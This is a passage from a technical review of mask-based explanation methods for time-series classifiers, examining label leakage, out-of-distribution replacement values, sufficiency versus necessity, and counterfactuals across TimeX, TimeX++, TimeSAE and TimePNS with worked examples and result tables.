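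Zheng and colleagues use the reverse direction in the general objective of their 2026 extension, but their attribution formula uses the reference series as the target, which the conditioner is supposed to repair. They write that the penalty "mathematically eliminates" the out-of-distribution problem, but a penalty with a finite weight can only reduce it.

The conditioner can restore what the mask removes because it receives the whole series, including the dropped values. Suppose half the series in the pulse dataset have a pulse of height 2 at A3 and A4 and the rest have zeros there, so both cells have a mean of 1. If the mask drops both cells from a series with a pulse, the conditioner supplies the replacements. The table gives the prediction loss and the distance loss for three possible replacements, leaving out the constant that the noise adds to the distance.

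| Value in A3 and A4 | Output for "pulse" | L_LC | L_dr | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 0.500 | 0.180 | 0 | 0.180 |
| 1.5 | 0.881 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.064 |
| 2 (the original) | 0.982 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

Restoring half of the missing height gives the lowest sum of these choices. Even full restoration gives a lower sum than leaving the cells at their mean, and it produces a more realistic series, since no real series has a pulse of height 1 or 1.5. The prediction is then preserved even though the mask has dropped the only cells that matter, so the generator is penalized less for dropping them.

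Because L_dr averages over all cells, the penalty for restoring a fixed number of cells shrinks as series get longer. Restoring two cells in a heartbeat of 360 steps would incur a thirtieth of the penalty it does here. Without L_dr there would be no penalty, and removing that term does ruin the explanations. A conditioner this small cannot reproduce every detail of a series, but it needs little capacity to restore a pulse that is typical of its class.

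### How realistic the repaired series are

*TimeX++* compares the conditioner's series with series that have zeros, averages or independent noise in the dropped cells. Log-density measures how plausible each series is under a smoothed estimate of the real data, and values closer to zero are better. KL divergence and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measure the distance between each set of altered series and the real series, so lower is better. MMD compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets.

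| Dataset | Dropped cells | Log-density | KL | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | zeros | −36.7 | 0.144 | 0.077 |
| FreqShapes | averages | −36.5 | 0.147 | 0.078 |
| FreqShapes | noise | −53.9 | 0.289 | 0.024 |
| FreqShapes | conditioner | −28.8 | 0.096 | 0.016 |
| SeqComb-UV | zeros | −90.1 | 0.399 | 0.167 |
| SeqComb-UV | averages | −83.0 | 0.325 | 0.111 |
| SeqComb-UV | noise | −100.0 | 0.498 | 0.009 |
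| SeqComb-UV | conditioner | −57.9 | 0.060 | 0.078 |

The conditioner scores best in five of the six comparisons, all except MMD on SeqComb-UV, where independent noise scores nine times better. But noise has the worst log-density and KL divergence on both datasets, so on SeqComb-UV it is the most realistic option by MMD and the least realistic by the other two measures. This may be because noise reproduces the spread of the real values, unlike zeros and averages, and MMD as used here is more sensitive to spread than to shape.

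All three measures are limited in the same way as the ContraLSP comparison, because a conditioner that returned the original series would score best. The results show that the repaired series are mostly closer to the real data, but they don't show that the dropped evidence is gone from them.

A better test is whether realism improves explanations. Removing the L_KL term lowered AUPRC substantially on FreqShapes, from 0.891 to 0.830, but only slightly on SeqComb-MV, from 0.759 to 0.748, and on ECG, from 0.660 to 0.642.

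The ablation of L_LC, the only term that involves the classifier, is more surprising. Without it, AUPRC fell to 0.225 on FreqShapes and 0.095 on SeqComb-MV, as expected, but only to 0.621 on ECG. A generator trained without any information from the classifier therefore found the known salient cells in ECG better than TimeX (0.472) and integrated gradients (0.418). The remaining terms are apparently enough to find the heartbeat's central spike, which counts as salient in this benchmark. Most of TimeX++'s score on ECG is thus not evidence that it explains the classifier.

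### When the whole dataset changes

Even with perfect replacement values, the series to be explained may itself come from a different distribution than the training data. Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (*TimeSAE*, 2026) tested several explainers, including their own, on such series.

TimeSAE is trained without masks. It is a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each series with a few active concepts from a large learned set, then rebuilds the series from them. The loss penalises reconstruction errors, the number of active concepts, and any difference between the model's outputs for the original and rebuilt series. As in TimeX++, the original model receives a generated series as input. Training also mixes concepts from different series into new combinations and decodes them, and another loss term penalises the encoder if it fails to recover the same concepts.

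The main test applied explainers trained on ETTh1, an energy forecasting dataset, to ETTh2, which comes from a different place and has different seasonal patterns. The faithfulness score measures how much the model's output changes when the method removes the components it identifies as relevant.

| Method | AUPRC, ETTh1 | AUPRC, ETTh2 | Faithfulness, ETTh1 | Faithfulness, ETTh2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
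| Integrated gradients | 0.418 | 0.388 | 1.36 | 1.28 |
| TimeX | 0.702 | 0.611 | 1.71 | 1.66 |
| TimeX++ | 0.719 | 0.628 | 1.78 | 1.73 |
| TimeSAE | 0.741 | 0.641 | 2.12 | 2.09 |

All four methods got worse. The AUPRC of TimeX and TimeX++ fell by 0.091, about three times as much as that of integrated gradients, which has no trained parts that could become outdated. Both still scored far higher than integrated gradients on the new dataset.

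Oublal and colleagues report that TimeSAE degrades much less than earlier methods. This holds for faithfulness, where TimeSAE lost 0.03 and TimeX++ lost 0.05, but not for AUPRC, where TimeSAE's drop of 0.100 is the largest of the four. In four further tests, including a change from weather to energy data, TimeSAE led TimeX++ in AUPRC by 0.010 to 0.018, less than the standard deviations, which were above 0.03.

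The TimeSAE paper attributes the method's robustness to its concept-mixing term, but the ablation that removes this term uses only FreqShapes, so it doesn't test robustness to a change of dataset. The paper also reports identical results for TimeSAE on FreqShapes and ETTh1 (an AUPRC of 0.741 and a faithfulness score of 2.12), so one set may be mislabeled. These experiments are good evidence that learned explainers get worse on unfamiliar data, but weak evidence that TimeSAE solves the problem. ETTh1 and ETTh2 are also forecasting datasets, so the results may not hold for classifiers.

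### What access each method needs

| Method | Model that judges the series | Access needed for training | Access needed for a new series |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExtrMask and ContraLSP | original classifier | gradients | gradients, to fit a new mask |
| TimeX | fine-tuned copy | encoder weights, embeddings and outputs | none |
| TimeX++ | original classifier | gradients | none |

TimeX needs the most access to the original classifier, although it never sends a gradient through that classifier. Someone with only the classifier's outputs could compute the prediction loss but not the embedding loss, and would have to train the second model from scratch. The ablation with only the prediction loss does not show how well this would work, because its second model still started from the classifier's weights.

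*TimeX++* presents its lower requirements as an advantage and says that it treats the classifier as a black box. This is true in the sense that it does not need to know the architecture or copy the weights. But its algorithm updates the conditioner's weights θ with the gradient of the total loss, and for L_LC the chain rule gives

∂L_LC/∂θ = ∂L_LC/∂F × ∂F/∂x̃ × ∂x̃/∂θ

The middle factor is the classifier's gradient with respect to its input. The algorithm includes no procedure for estimating this gradient from the classifier's outputs, so TimeX++ as published cannot explain a commercial service that returns only predictions. The training algorithm in the extension by Zheng and colleagues, who also call the classifier a black box, has no such procedure either.

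Training TimeSAE also requires either gradients through the explained model or some way to estimate them, because two terms of its loss depend on the model's output for a generated series. Oublal and colleagues nonetheless write that TimeSAE needs no access to the model's structure, parameters or internal activations, and the models they explain include TimeGPT, a forecasting model they reach through an API.

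Estimating the service's gradients is possible but takes a lot of computation. The simplest way is to change one cell at a time and record the change in the output. For a heartbeat with 360 cells, this takes 360 extra classifier runs per training step, or about 33 million for one pass through the 92,511 heartbeats in the ECG dataset. The score-function estimator needs fewer runs per step, but its estimates are noisy. It takes less computation to train a second network to imitate the service's predictions and use that network's gradients, but the masks might then explain the imitation instead of the service, as they can with TimeX.

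## Masks that give away the class without explaining it

When a second network trains alongside the generator, the two can learn to preserve the prediction with masks that explain nothing. In the pulse dataset, where half the series have a pulse in A3 and A4, the generator could keep only the noise cell B1 when there is a pulse and only the noise cell B6 when there isn't. If zeros fill the dropped cells, a surrogate trained on these masked series only has to check which of the two cells isn't zero, and it will agree with the classifier on every series. This is called signalling, where the position of the kept cell reveals the class, whatever its value.

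The original classifier doesn't use this code. It uses only A3 and A4, which are now always zero, so it outputs 0.018 for every masked series. This exposes the trick only for series with a pulse, where the output was 0.982 before masking. The output for series without a pulse was already 0.018. Over the whole dataset, agreement falls from 100% to 50%.

### Why training can produce a code

The generator reads the whole series, so it can infer the class before it chooses a mask. It can then encode the class in the mask. If it keeps one cell out of twelve, for example, the position of that cell can indicate any of twelve classes. The judge (the model that evaluates the masked series) trains together with the generator, so it can learn this code. The prediction loss rewards agreement between the judge's output and the classifier's, regardless of how the judge produced its output.

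The penalties on the keep probabilities can further favor a code. At r = 0.5, the KL penalty is zero only for cells with a keep probability of 0.5. A code for two classes needs just one cell with a keep probability of 0 or 1, for a penalty of 0.69, while a table that always keeps A3 and A4 incurs 1.39. The gap is much wider for longer patterns. In SeqComb-UV, two cells fixed at 0 or 1 are enough to encode the four classes, while always keeping the 20 to 40 salient cells of a typical series would add a penalty of 13.9 to 27.7.

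In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this result for selectors whose penalty grows with every feature they keep. If the input fully determines the class and there are no more classes than features, the best solution for a jointly trained selector and judge keeps at most one feature per example. If the input leaves the class uncertain, different selections can encode different levels of uncertainty.

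The value of a kept cell can also encode the class. In an example from *TimeX++*, every value in a series is −1 or 1 at random, and the class is 1 if the n-th value is positive and 0 otherwise. The explainer keeps a cell with the value 1 when the class is 0 and a cell with the value −1 when the class is 1, so anyone who knows this rule can read the class from the kept value. But the mask never contains the n-th cell, which alone determines the class, unless all the values in the series are the same.

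### Classifying a digit from one pixel

Jethani and colleagues tested feature selectors on images of handwritten digits. L2X, INVASE and BASE-X each train the selector together with the model that evaluates its selections. The researchers built BASE-X as a control, using the same penalty and gradient estimator as their own method, REAL-X.

REAL-X trains its judge on random masks instead:

judge: maximise the average of log q(y | x masked by R), where R keeps each feature with probability 0.5, independently of x

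The selector then learns to keep few features while still letting this judge predict the class. Because R is independent of the image, the positions of the kept pixels carry no information about the digit during the judge's training, so the judge can't learn to infer the digit from them. With enough data and capacity, it learns the probability of each class given the kept features alone. EVAL-X, the researchers' evaluation method, trains a separate judge in the same way and uses it to check selections from any method.

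| Method | Accuracy with its own judge | Accuracy with the EVAL-X judge |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel per image | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

A model with access to the full images reached 97.8%. L2X came close with a single pixel. One pixel cannot identify a digit, so the selector must have classified the image. BASE-X often kept few or no pixels for the digits 1 and 7.

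The EVAL-X scores favour REAL-X, whose selector was trained against the same kind of judge. Random masks of a 784-pixel image also keep 392 pixels, give or take 14, so the EVAL-X judge was trained on practically no very sparse selections. This may explain part of the drop for INVASE and BASE-X, but it doesn't explain the drop for L2X.

The chest X-ray experiment tested whether methods could tell enlarged hearts from normal ones. Under EVAL-X, the three jointly trained methods fell to between 51.7% and 54.0%, close to guessing. Two radiologists also ranked the selections for 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for the diagnosis, a test that doesn't depend on EVAL-X. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, ahead of BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57.

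Training a new judge on the finished masks, as the ROAR test does to avoid out-of-distribution inputs, would not have caught the problem. Jethani and colleagues warn that the new judge can learn to predict the class from the mask itself.

### Cells that decide which other cells matter

Signalling is harder to spot when the kept cells are relevant. Suppose a machine's fault detector uses the temperature channel in one operating mode and the vibration channel in the other, and a third channel records the mode. A mask that keeps temperature in the first mode and vibration in the second reveals the mode, so a jointly trained judge doesn't need the mode channel. The explanation looks sensible but omits the mode channel, which the detector uses in every series.

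Jethani and colleagues tested this with synthetic data in which the sign of one feature determines which of the others affect the class. REAL-X always kept that feature, while the jointly trained methods kept it in 24% to 62% of examples, depending on the method and dataset. Yet INVASE's accuracy with its own judge was within 1.2 percentage points of REAL-X's on all three datasets, so the omissions could not be detected from accuracy. REAL-X did keep more irrelevant features, which made up as much as 10.7% of its selections, compared with at most 3.1% for INVASE.

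In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) trace such leaks to fixed replacement values. If zeros appear only where values were dropped, the judge can easily recover the mask. They keep joint training but replace dropped values with random draws from each feature's own distribution, and found no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features. They also criticize REAL-X because its judge has to predict well from any subset of features, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features.

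TimeX uses similar random draws when it masks values directly. In the pulse example, these draws would hide the code, because a kept noise cell looks like a replaced one. They hide much less in a smooth series such as the sine wave, where a network could locate the kept stretches by their smoothness. When TimeX masks attention instead, the surrogate gets no information from the dropped time steps, which makes the mask easy to detect.

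### Hiding the evidence against a class

A different leak affects methods that explain one chosen class, including integrated gradients. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) show in *Don't be fooled* that such methods can give low scores to features that count against the class. Keeping only the top-scored features then makes the class look too likely. In their example, omitting the word "denies" from "denies chest pain" raises a patient's apparent risk of readmission from 55% to 80%.

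They tested seven of these methods on ECGs, retinal images and hospital discharge notes, using a judge trained on random masks. When explaining the true label, many of the methods let the judge predict it better from some of the features than from all the features. Leakage is more likely to be the main cause than an imperfect judge, which could also produce this result. Methods that compare the probabilities of all classes, which in theory cannot leak the label on average, exceeded the full-feature score by much less.

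On average, explaining the predicted class instead of the true one stops the true label from leaking, though the predicted class can still look too likely. In that setting, REAL-X scored best on ECGs, with a log-likelihood of −0.068 averaged over selections of different sizes, compared with −0.128 for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients came second of ten methods on retinal images. On discharge notes, the methods that explain a single class did better on average.

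TimeX++ compares the probabilities of all classes before and after masking, so its loss discourages masks that hide evidence against the predicted class, but only mildly. In a two-class problem, raising the predicted class's probability from 55% to 80% adds only 0.036 to a loss that can reach 0.693.

### How exposed TimeX is

*TimeX++* objects that the surrogate in TimeX could learn to read the class from a signal in the mask. This is plausible because the surrogate trains together with the generator. *TimeX++* wrongly describes the TimeX loss as a cross-entropy with the true label, but masks that merely encode the class would also satisfy the actual pairwise loss.

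The embedding loss makes signalling harder, because the surrogate also has to reproduce how similar the series are to one another. Suppose the original classifier's embeddings of two heartbeats from the same class have a cosine similarity of 0.6. A surrogate that gets only the class from the mask has to give both heartbeats the same embedding, with a similarity of 1, so the pair adds (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 to the sum in the loss. To avoid this, the mask would have to encode roughly where each series lies in the embedding space. A mask of 360 cells has room for that, but such a code is harder to learn than a class label. The protection is weaker if the classifier packs each class into a tight cluster, since the similarities within a class are then close to 1.

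An ablation by Queen and colleagues is consistent with this. Removing the embedding loss reduced AUPRC from 0.832 to 0.263 on FreqShapes and from 0.688 to 0.079 on SeqComb-MV, where a random map would score about 0.04. However, removing the prediction loss instead had much the same effect (0.232 and 0.076), so training may have failed in both cases. If the surrogate still agreed with the classifier despite the useless maps, that would suggest signalling rather than failed training, but the ablation table lists only the maps' scores.

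With both losses in place, TimeX's 0.688 on SeqComb-MV rules out a pure code there, though some leakage could remain.

### The conditioner in TimeX++

TimeX++ judges masks with the original classifier, which cannot learn a code. But the conditioner trains together with the generator and, as the pulse example showed, can restore a pattern that the mask has dropped. The conditioner can do this without a signal from the mask, so the classifier can output the right class whatever the mask keeps.

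Only the distance loss to the noise-filled reference discourages this directly. Removing it had a drastic effect on AUPRC:

| Dataset | With distance loss | Without |
|---|---|---|
| ECG | 0.660 | 0.152 |
| FreqShapes | 0.891 | 0.194 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.759 | 0.069 |

We would expect this result if the conditioner restored the class from dropped cells, but it doesn't prove that the conditioner did so. The distance loss is also the only term that trains the conditioner to keep the cells a mask selects and replace the others. Without it, the mask is just an extra input, and the generator may have nothing useful to learn from even if the conditioner restores nothing. *TimeX++* gives a similar reason, that no reference is left from which to generate an explanation. The ablation also doesn't show how much the conditioner restores when the distance loss is present.

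The paper also credits the absence of label leakage for TimeX++'s narrower error bars in tests that hide low-scored cells. It doesn't test that explanation, and the narrower error bars could have other causes.

Zheng and colleagues penalise changes outside the mask in the general objective of their extension. This makes sense for counterfactuals, where the mask marks the cells that may change. Applied literally to an ordinary explanation, the penalty would reward the conditioner for leaving every dropped cell at its original value, which is the leak. However, their version for ordinary explanations still starts from a noise-filled reference.

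### How to test for leaks

No published work, including papers from 2025 and 2026, seems to test time-series mask generators directly for leakage. One could test the conditioner by replacing the dropped cells in its input with those of a series from another class. If the classifier's prediction switches to that class, the conditioner was using the dropped cells. Swapping in cells from a series of the same class would show how much of the effect comes from mixing two series.

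*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports a similar test for image classifiers that explain their decisions by pointing to parts of the image. The test encodes each part in isolation, so that no part carries information from the rest of the image. For one such classifier, ProtoPNet, accuracy on a dataset of flowers fell from 97.6% to 65.4%, then rose to 82.9% after retraining with isolated parts. Retraining recovered more than half of the drop, so a test without it would have overstated how much the classifier needed the leaked information.

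Retraining is riskier for TimeX++. A conditioner that receives only the kept cells and the mask can no longer copy the dropped values, but if it trains together with the generator, the generator can learn to encode the class in the mask and the conditioner can learn to decode it. Training this conditioner beforehand on random masks and then freezing it would prevent both problems.

To suit time series, the random masks should vary in the share of cells they keep and include unbroken stretches. If each cell of a 200-step series has an even chance of being kept, a mask keeps about 100 cells, give or take 7, and almost never a single unbroken stretch of 20.

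Even a perfect judge of this kind can accept the wrong cells. If channels A and B were identical, it would accept a pulse in B in place of one in A, as would the surrogate in TimeX.

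## Cells that are enough for a prediction and cells it cannot do without

If the prediction survives when a mask removes everything else, the kept cells are enough for it. Whether the prediction needs those cells is a separate question, and answering it takes a second test that removes the kept cells and leaves the rest. The two tests give two definitions:

- A mask is sufficient if the classifier predicts the same class when only the mask's cells keep their values.
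- A mask is necessary if the classifier predicts a different class when only the mask's cells lose their values.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines graded versions of sufficiency and necessity with a tolerance ε. A mask is ε-sufficient if keeping only its cells leaves the classifier's output within ε of the original. It is ε-necessary if removing its cells brings the output within ε of what the classifier returns when every cell is replaced, which is stricter than requiring the predicted class to change.

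In the original pulse example, A3 and A4 pass both tests, because the output is 0.982 with only these two cells and 0.018 without them. The mask that keeps all twelve cells also passes both, so the search still needs a penalty on mask size.

### The same pulse in two channels

Now suppose channel B carries the same pulse as channel A, and the classifier uses the larger of the two channel means over steps 3 and 4. Zeros replace the removed cells.

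| Cells in the mask | Output with only these kept | Output with only these removed |
|---|---|---|
| A3, A4 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| B3, B4 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| A3, B3 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A3, A4, B3, B4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

Channels A and B are each sufficient for the prediction, but neither is necessary. A generator trained to preserve predictions has the same loss whichever channel it keeps, so two training runs that differ only in their random seed may return masks with no cell in common. This differs from the earlier case where B copied A, because the classifier there used only A, whereas here it can use either channel.

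The smallest sufficient mask is one candidate for the correct mask, but there are two such masks. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) describes the same problem in text, where the pair "Tastes" and "good" and the pair "Tastes" and "refreshing" can each be enough for a prediction. Ideally an explainer would return every such set, but many return only one.

Another candidate is the union of the two. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* proposes minimising a weighted sum of the two errors under a limit on the number of cells:

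α × (error in sufficiency) + (1 − α) × (error in necessity)

With α = ½, the best two-cell masks in the example score 0.482, while the four-cell mask scores 0. The four-cell mask is better for an engineer who wants to know which sensors can influence the prediction, but it doesn't show that one channel would have been enough. Keeping only the cells that appear in every sufficient mask doesn't work either, because no cell appears in all of them.

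The complete answer is "A3 and A4, or B3 and B4", which no single mask can express.

The smallest sets whose removal substantially lowers the output are A3 with B3, A3 with B4, A4 with B3, and A4 with B4. Each takes one cell from each sufficient mask. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves that, in general, the smallest prediction-changing sets are exactly the smallest sets that share a member with every minimal sufficient set, and that the same holds with the two kinds of set swapped. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) traces the result to older work on diagnosing faulty systems. The rule holds when "sufficient" means that the prediction survives every possible value of the other cells. If the other cells get fixed replacement values instead, the rule can fail, because adding a cell to a sufficient mask may change the prediction.

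*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures a feature's necessity by how often altering that feature alone changes the prediction. All four pulse cells would score zero on this measure, as interchangeable cells do under occlusion.

### The probabilities in TimePNS

Ma and colleagues designed TimePNS to remove cells that correlate with the prediction but are not essential to it. Their motivating example is a heart attack on an ECG, which shows a raised segment and a matching dip. They write that either pattern alone can preserve the prediction, but that masking the raised segment flips it while masking the dip does not.

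These claims are hard to reconcile. Removing the raised segment leaves the dip in place, so if the dip alone is enough, the prediction could flip only if the rest of the recording counted against a heart attack strongly enough to outweigh the dip. If instead the classifier ignores the dip, the dip alone would already fail a sufficiency test on the original classifier. Necessity is most useful when the classifier can use both patterns to different degrees.

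TimePNS defines three probabilities for a mask M, taken over random replacement values:

PS(M) = P(class preserved with only M kept | class changed with M removed)

PN(M) = P(class changed with M removed | class preserved with only M kept)

PNS(M) = P(class preserved with only M kept, and class changed with M removed)

The names come from Judea Pearl's work on causation, but the conditions differ. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) describes Pearl's probability of sufficiency as the probability that introducing the cause would produce the effect in cases where both are absent, and his probability of necessity as the probability that removing the cause would prevent the effect in cases where both are present. In TimePNS, each probability depends on the result of the other masking test.

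For one series and a fixed mask, that condition does not change the value. The first test draws random values for the dropped cells, and the second draws them for the kept cells. TimePNS draws each cell independently, so the two test results are independent and PNS is the product of their success rates.

The condition can leave PS undefined, though. In the two-channel example, removing A never changes the class, so PS has no value for a mask of A3 and A4, even though keeping these cells always preserves the prediction. The PNS of this mask is 0. Suppose half the series have the pulse in both channels and the rest have zeros there, so each pulse cell has a mean and standard deviation of 1. The four-cell mask then has a PNS of 0.25, because removing it changes the class only if the random means in both channels fall below 1, and each does so half the time.

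### From a sufficient mask to necessity scores

Ma and colleagues consider optimising PNS directly too computationally demanding, so TimePNS trains in two stages. The first stage trains a generator to preserve the prediction, with the usual penalties on the keep probabilities. It fills dropped cells with independent noise and passes the result directly to the original classifier, so training needs the classifier's gradients. It has neither the fine-tuned copy of the classifier used in TimeX nor the conditioner used in TimeX++ to handle out-of-distribution inputs.

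The first stage also trains a model of how the series came about. An encoder converts the series into latent factors, hidden variables that by assumption generate the measurements:

x(t) = h(z(t))

z(t,i) = fᵢ(earlier factors, other factors at time t, noise(t,i))

A decoder converts the factors back into a series. Other networks recover the noise terms from the factors, and the derivatives of these networks indicate which factors influence which others.

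In the second stage, TimePNS sets one factor at one time step to a reference value, holds all the other noise terms fixed, and calculates how the change spreads to other factors. Suppose a factor equals the pulse height in channel A, and its value at step 4 is 0.8 times its value at step 3 plus noise. If the height is 2 at both steps, the noise at step 4 is 0.4. Setting the factor to 0 at step 3 then lowers it to 0.4 at step 4. The decoded series has A3 = 0 and A4 = 0.4, and the output of the original pulse classifier drops from 0.982 to 0.039.

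The drop, or zero if the output rises, is the factor's necessity score:

score(t,i) = max(0, F(x) − F(decoded series after the intervention))

Step 3 has a score of 0.943. Step 4 has a score of only 0.482 because an intervention there cannot affect step 3. The classifier treats A3 and A4 identically, so the difference in scores comes from how the data are generated.

This spreading helps with redundant channels. If one factor drives the pulse in both A and B, a single intervention lowers both, and the score is again 0.943 instead of zero. But a classifier that reads only A would produce the same score, so one cannot tell from the score which channel the classifier uses. If the model learns a separate factor for each channel, both score zero.

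These scores, which Ma and colleagues call soft probabilities of necessity, measure how much confidence falls when one factor is changed. They do not estimate PN(M), which concerns whether the class changes when a whole mask is removed. The formula also compares the original series with a decoded one, so an inaccurate decoder can lower the confidence by itself.

A small network, the gate, then learns to multiply each factor at each time step by a number between 0 and 1. One loss trains it to keep the classifier's prediction on the decoded result the same as the original class. The other trains its values for each factor to rise and fall over time with that factor's necessity scores. TimePNS applies both losses only to series whose first-stage mask preserves the prediction. The second loss ignores the average and scale of the scores, so scores of 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 0 give the same target as 0,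 0.001, 0.002 and 0. The gate therefore learns from this loss when each factor matters, but has to learn which factors matter most from the first loss.

Finally, a linear layer feeds the gated factors into the generator, which outputs the refined mask. Neither gate loss is computed by removing the refined mask's cells and running the classifier on what remains. A simpler system could train on that test directly, and *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* notes that Dabkowski and Gal proposed combining the two goals for images in 2017. Ma and colleagues' ablation compares TimePNS with its own first stage, so it doesn't show whether the causal model improves on this simpler approach.

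The interventions supply training targets, so explaining a new series doesn't require any. Training can still be slow, because testing every factor at every step of a series with 600 time steps and 17 factors would take 10,200 interventions. Ma and colleagues name this as a limitation.

### Assumptions about the latent causes

The causal model comes from Li, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identification of Temporally Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence*, who prove that the true factors can be recovered under certain conditions:

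- The mapping from factors to measurements is invertible, so no two combinations of factors produce the same measurements.
- The noise terms are independent of one another.
- The probability density of the factors given their past is smooth and never zero.
- Past values affect the present in sufficiently varied ways.
- The factors have few direct links to one another.

To identify the direction of links within a time step as well, any two directly linked factors must have different causes at earlier steps.

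Li and colleagues tested the method on six synthetic datasets, using a correlation-based score for how well the recovered factors match the true ones. The score was between 0.91 and 0.98 on the five datasets with sparse links, and 0.79 on the one with dense links. Nobody can calculate this score for real recordings, because the true factors are unknown.

TimePNS may not meet the conditions in several places. FreqShapes, one of its test datasets, has a single channel, so a continuous invertible mapping from factors to measurements allows only one factor per time step. The theory also identifies each factor only up to an unknown transformation, so a reference value of zero need not mean "no signal". Finally, TimePNS uses a linear approximation to calculate how changes spread. If a factor's next value were the square of its current one, lowering it from 2 to 0 would lower the next value by 4,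 but the approximation would give a drop of 8.

Even if the causal model is inaccurate, its rough signal may still help the generator produce a decent mask, though the theory offers little assurance that it will.

### Tests on real series

Ma and colleagues compared TimePNS with six other methods on three real datasets (Epilepsy, ERing and ArticularyWordRecognition). They first kept only the top-ranked cells and measured how well the classifier predicted, then removed those cells and measured how much worse it did. TimePNS did best in both tests on all three datasets. The second training stage improved on the first in both tests, which suggests that it is useful even if the causal interpretation is wrong. TimePNS also had the highest AUPRC on three synthetic datasets.

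Ma and colleagues also tested only the cells on which two methods disagreed. For each series, they took the top 25% of cells from TimePNS and from either TimeX or TimeX++. They then substituted random noise for the cells that only one method had selected, and recorded the change in the probability of the true class. The two groups of cells are equally large because both methods select the same number. Among series with confident predictions, replacing the cells unique to TimePNS caused the larger change more often in five of the six comparisons.

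This is moderate evidence for TimePNS. If neither method had an advantage, TimePNS would still win at least five of six independent comparisons 11% of the time, and these six are not independent because they share datasets and TimePNS masks. The test also treats rises and falls in the probability the same way, so a cell that hides evidence for the true class can score as highly as one that supports that class.

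On one Epilepsy series, TimeX, TimeX++ and TimePNS were compared using masks that cover the top 50% of time steps. All three masks preserved the prediction when the rest of the series was removed. Removing the selected steps instead lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.001 for TimeX, 0.514 for TimeX++ and 0.740 for TimePNS. With the TimeX mask, either half of the series was therefore enough for the prediction, just as either channel is enough in the pulse example. The TimeX mask preserves the prediction, as it was trained to do, but it doesn't show which steps the classifier needed. Because this is only one series, the result doesn't show how common the problem is.

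### Changing the prediction inside a mask

The 2026 version of TimeX++, by Zheng and colleagues, can also generate counterfactuals by changing the series inside the mask:

counterfactual = x + M ⊙ E

A second network reads the series and the mask and produces E, a table of changes. Training pushes the classifier's output on the counterfactual towards a chosen target class and penalises changes outside the mask. During training, the method also adds variation based on a random series from the target class. After training, the formula allows no change where M is 0, so the penalty restrains only this added variation.

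Changing only the cells in a sufficient mask cannot always produce a counterfactual. In the two-channel pulse example, no change to A alone can turn "pulse" into "no pulse", because B keeps the output at 0.982. To allow that change, the mask has to include a cell from each channel. Lowering A3 and B3 to −2, for example, would bring both means to 0 and the output to 0.018.

Zheng and colleagues train the explanation mask and the counterfactual mask separately, with different target labels and, by default, different values of r, so the two masks can differ. They present the counterfactual as causal verification of the explanation mask, but verifying that mask would require freezing it and searching for a counterfactual inside it.

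They compared TimeX++ with four methods that search for a counterfactual for each series. CoMTE, for example, copies in segments from a series of another class. The table shows results on heartbeats and on brain recordings of epileptic seizures. Success is the share of counterfactuals that reach the target class, and confidence is the average probability of that class.

| Dataset | Method | Success | Confidence | Share of cells changed | Mean absolute change |
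|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | CoMTE | 1.000 | 0.936 | 1.000 | 0.275 |
| ECG | AB-CF | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.701 | 0.189 |
| ECG | CONFETTI | 0.977 | 0.505 | 0.287 | 0.080 |
| ECG | M-CELS | 0.231 | 0.242 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| ECG | TimeX++ | 0.848 | 0.847 | 0.084 | 0.251 |
| Seizures | CoMTE | 1.000 | 0.852 | 0.996 | 0.633 |
| Seizures | AB-CF | 1.000 | 0.739 | 0.788 | 0.539 |
| Seizures | CONFETTI | 0.798 | 0.423 | 0.334 | 0.212 |
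| Seizures | M-CELS | 0.097 | 0.103 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Seizures | TimeX++ | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.139 | 0.255 |

TimeX++ achieves high confidence while changing few cells, which is a clear advantage on the seizure data. On ECG, 15% of its counterfactuals fail, and its changes are large. They average about 3.0 per changed cell (the mean change divided by the share of cells changed), compared with roughly 0.3 for CoMTE, AB-CF and CONFETTI. Its mean squared change, 0.767, is the highest of the five methods.

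Zheng and colleagues say that restricting changes to the mask guarantees meaningful shifts and prevents adversarial ones. But the mask restricts only where the changes occur, so a large, unnatural spike inside it could also flip the class. Their noise test offers some support for the claim, since more than 80% of the counterfactuals on two synthetic datasets still reached the target class with random noise added to half the time steps. Fragile adversarial changes would probably not survive that much noise, though the test might not rule out large artificial spikes.

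The speed advantage is more certain. Once trained, TimeX++ was over 100 times faster than the next fastest method, although its training time grows with the number of classes. The results show that the network can quickly find a few cells that let it control the prediction, but not that the original prediction depended on those cells.

### Why one class and not another

A cell can be necessary for a prediction without explaining why the classifier chose that class over a particular alternative. For example, suppose a classifier scores a recording 7 for heart attack, 5 for cardiac arrest and 4 for normal, before converting the scores to probabilities. One segment of the recording supports both heart attack and cardiac arrest, and another supports only heart attack. Removing the shared segment lowers the heart attack and cardiac arrest scores by 4 each, which changes the prediction to normal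 but leaves heart attack 2 points above cardiac arrest. Removing the other segment lowers only the heart attack score, by 3, which changes the prediction to cardiac arrest.

| Series | Heart attack | Cardiac arrest | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| without the shared segment | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| without the distinctive segment | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

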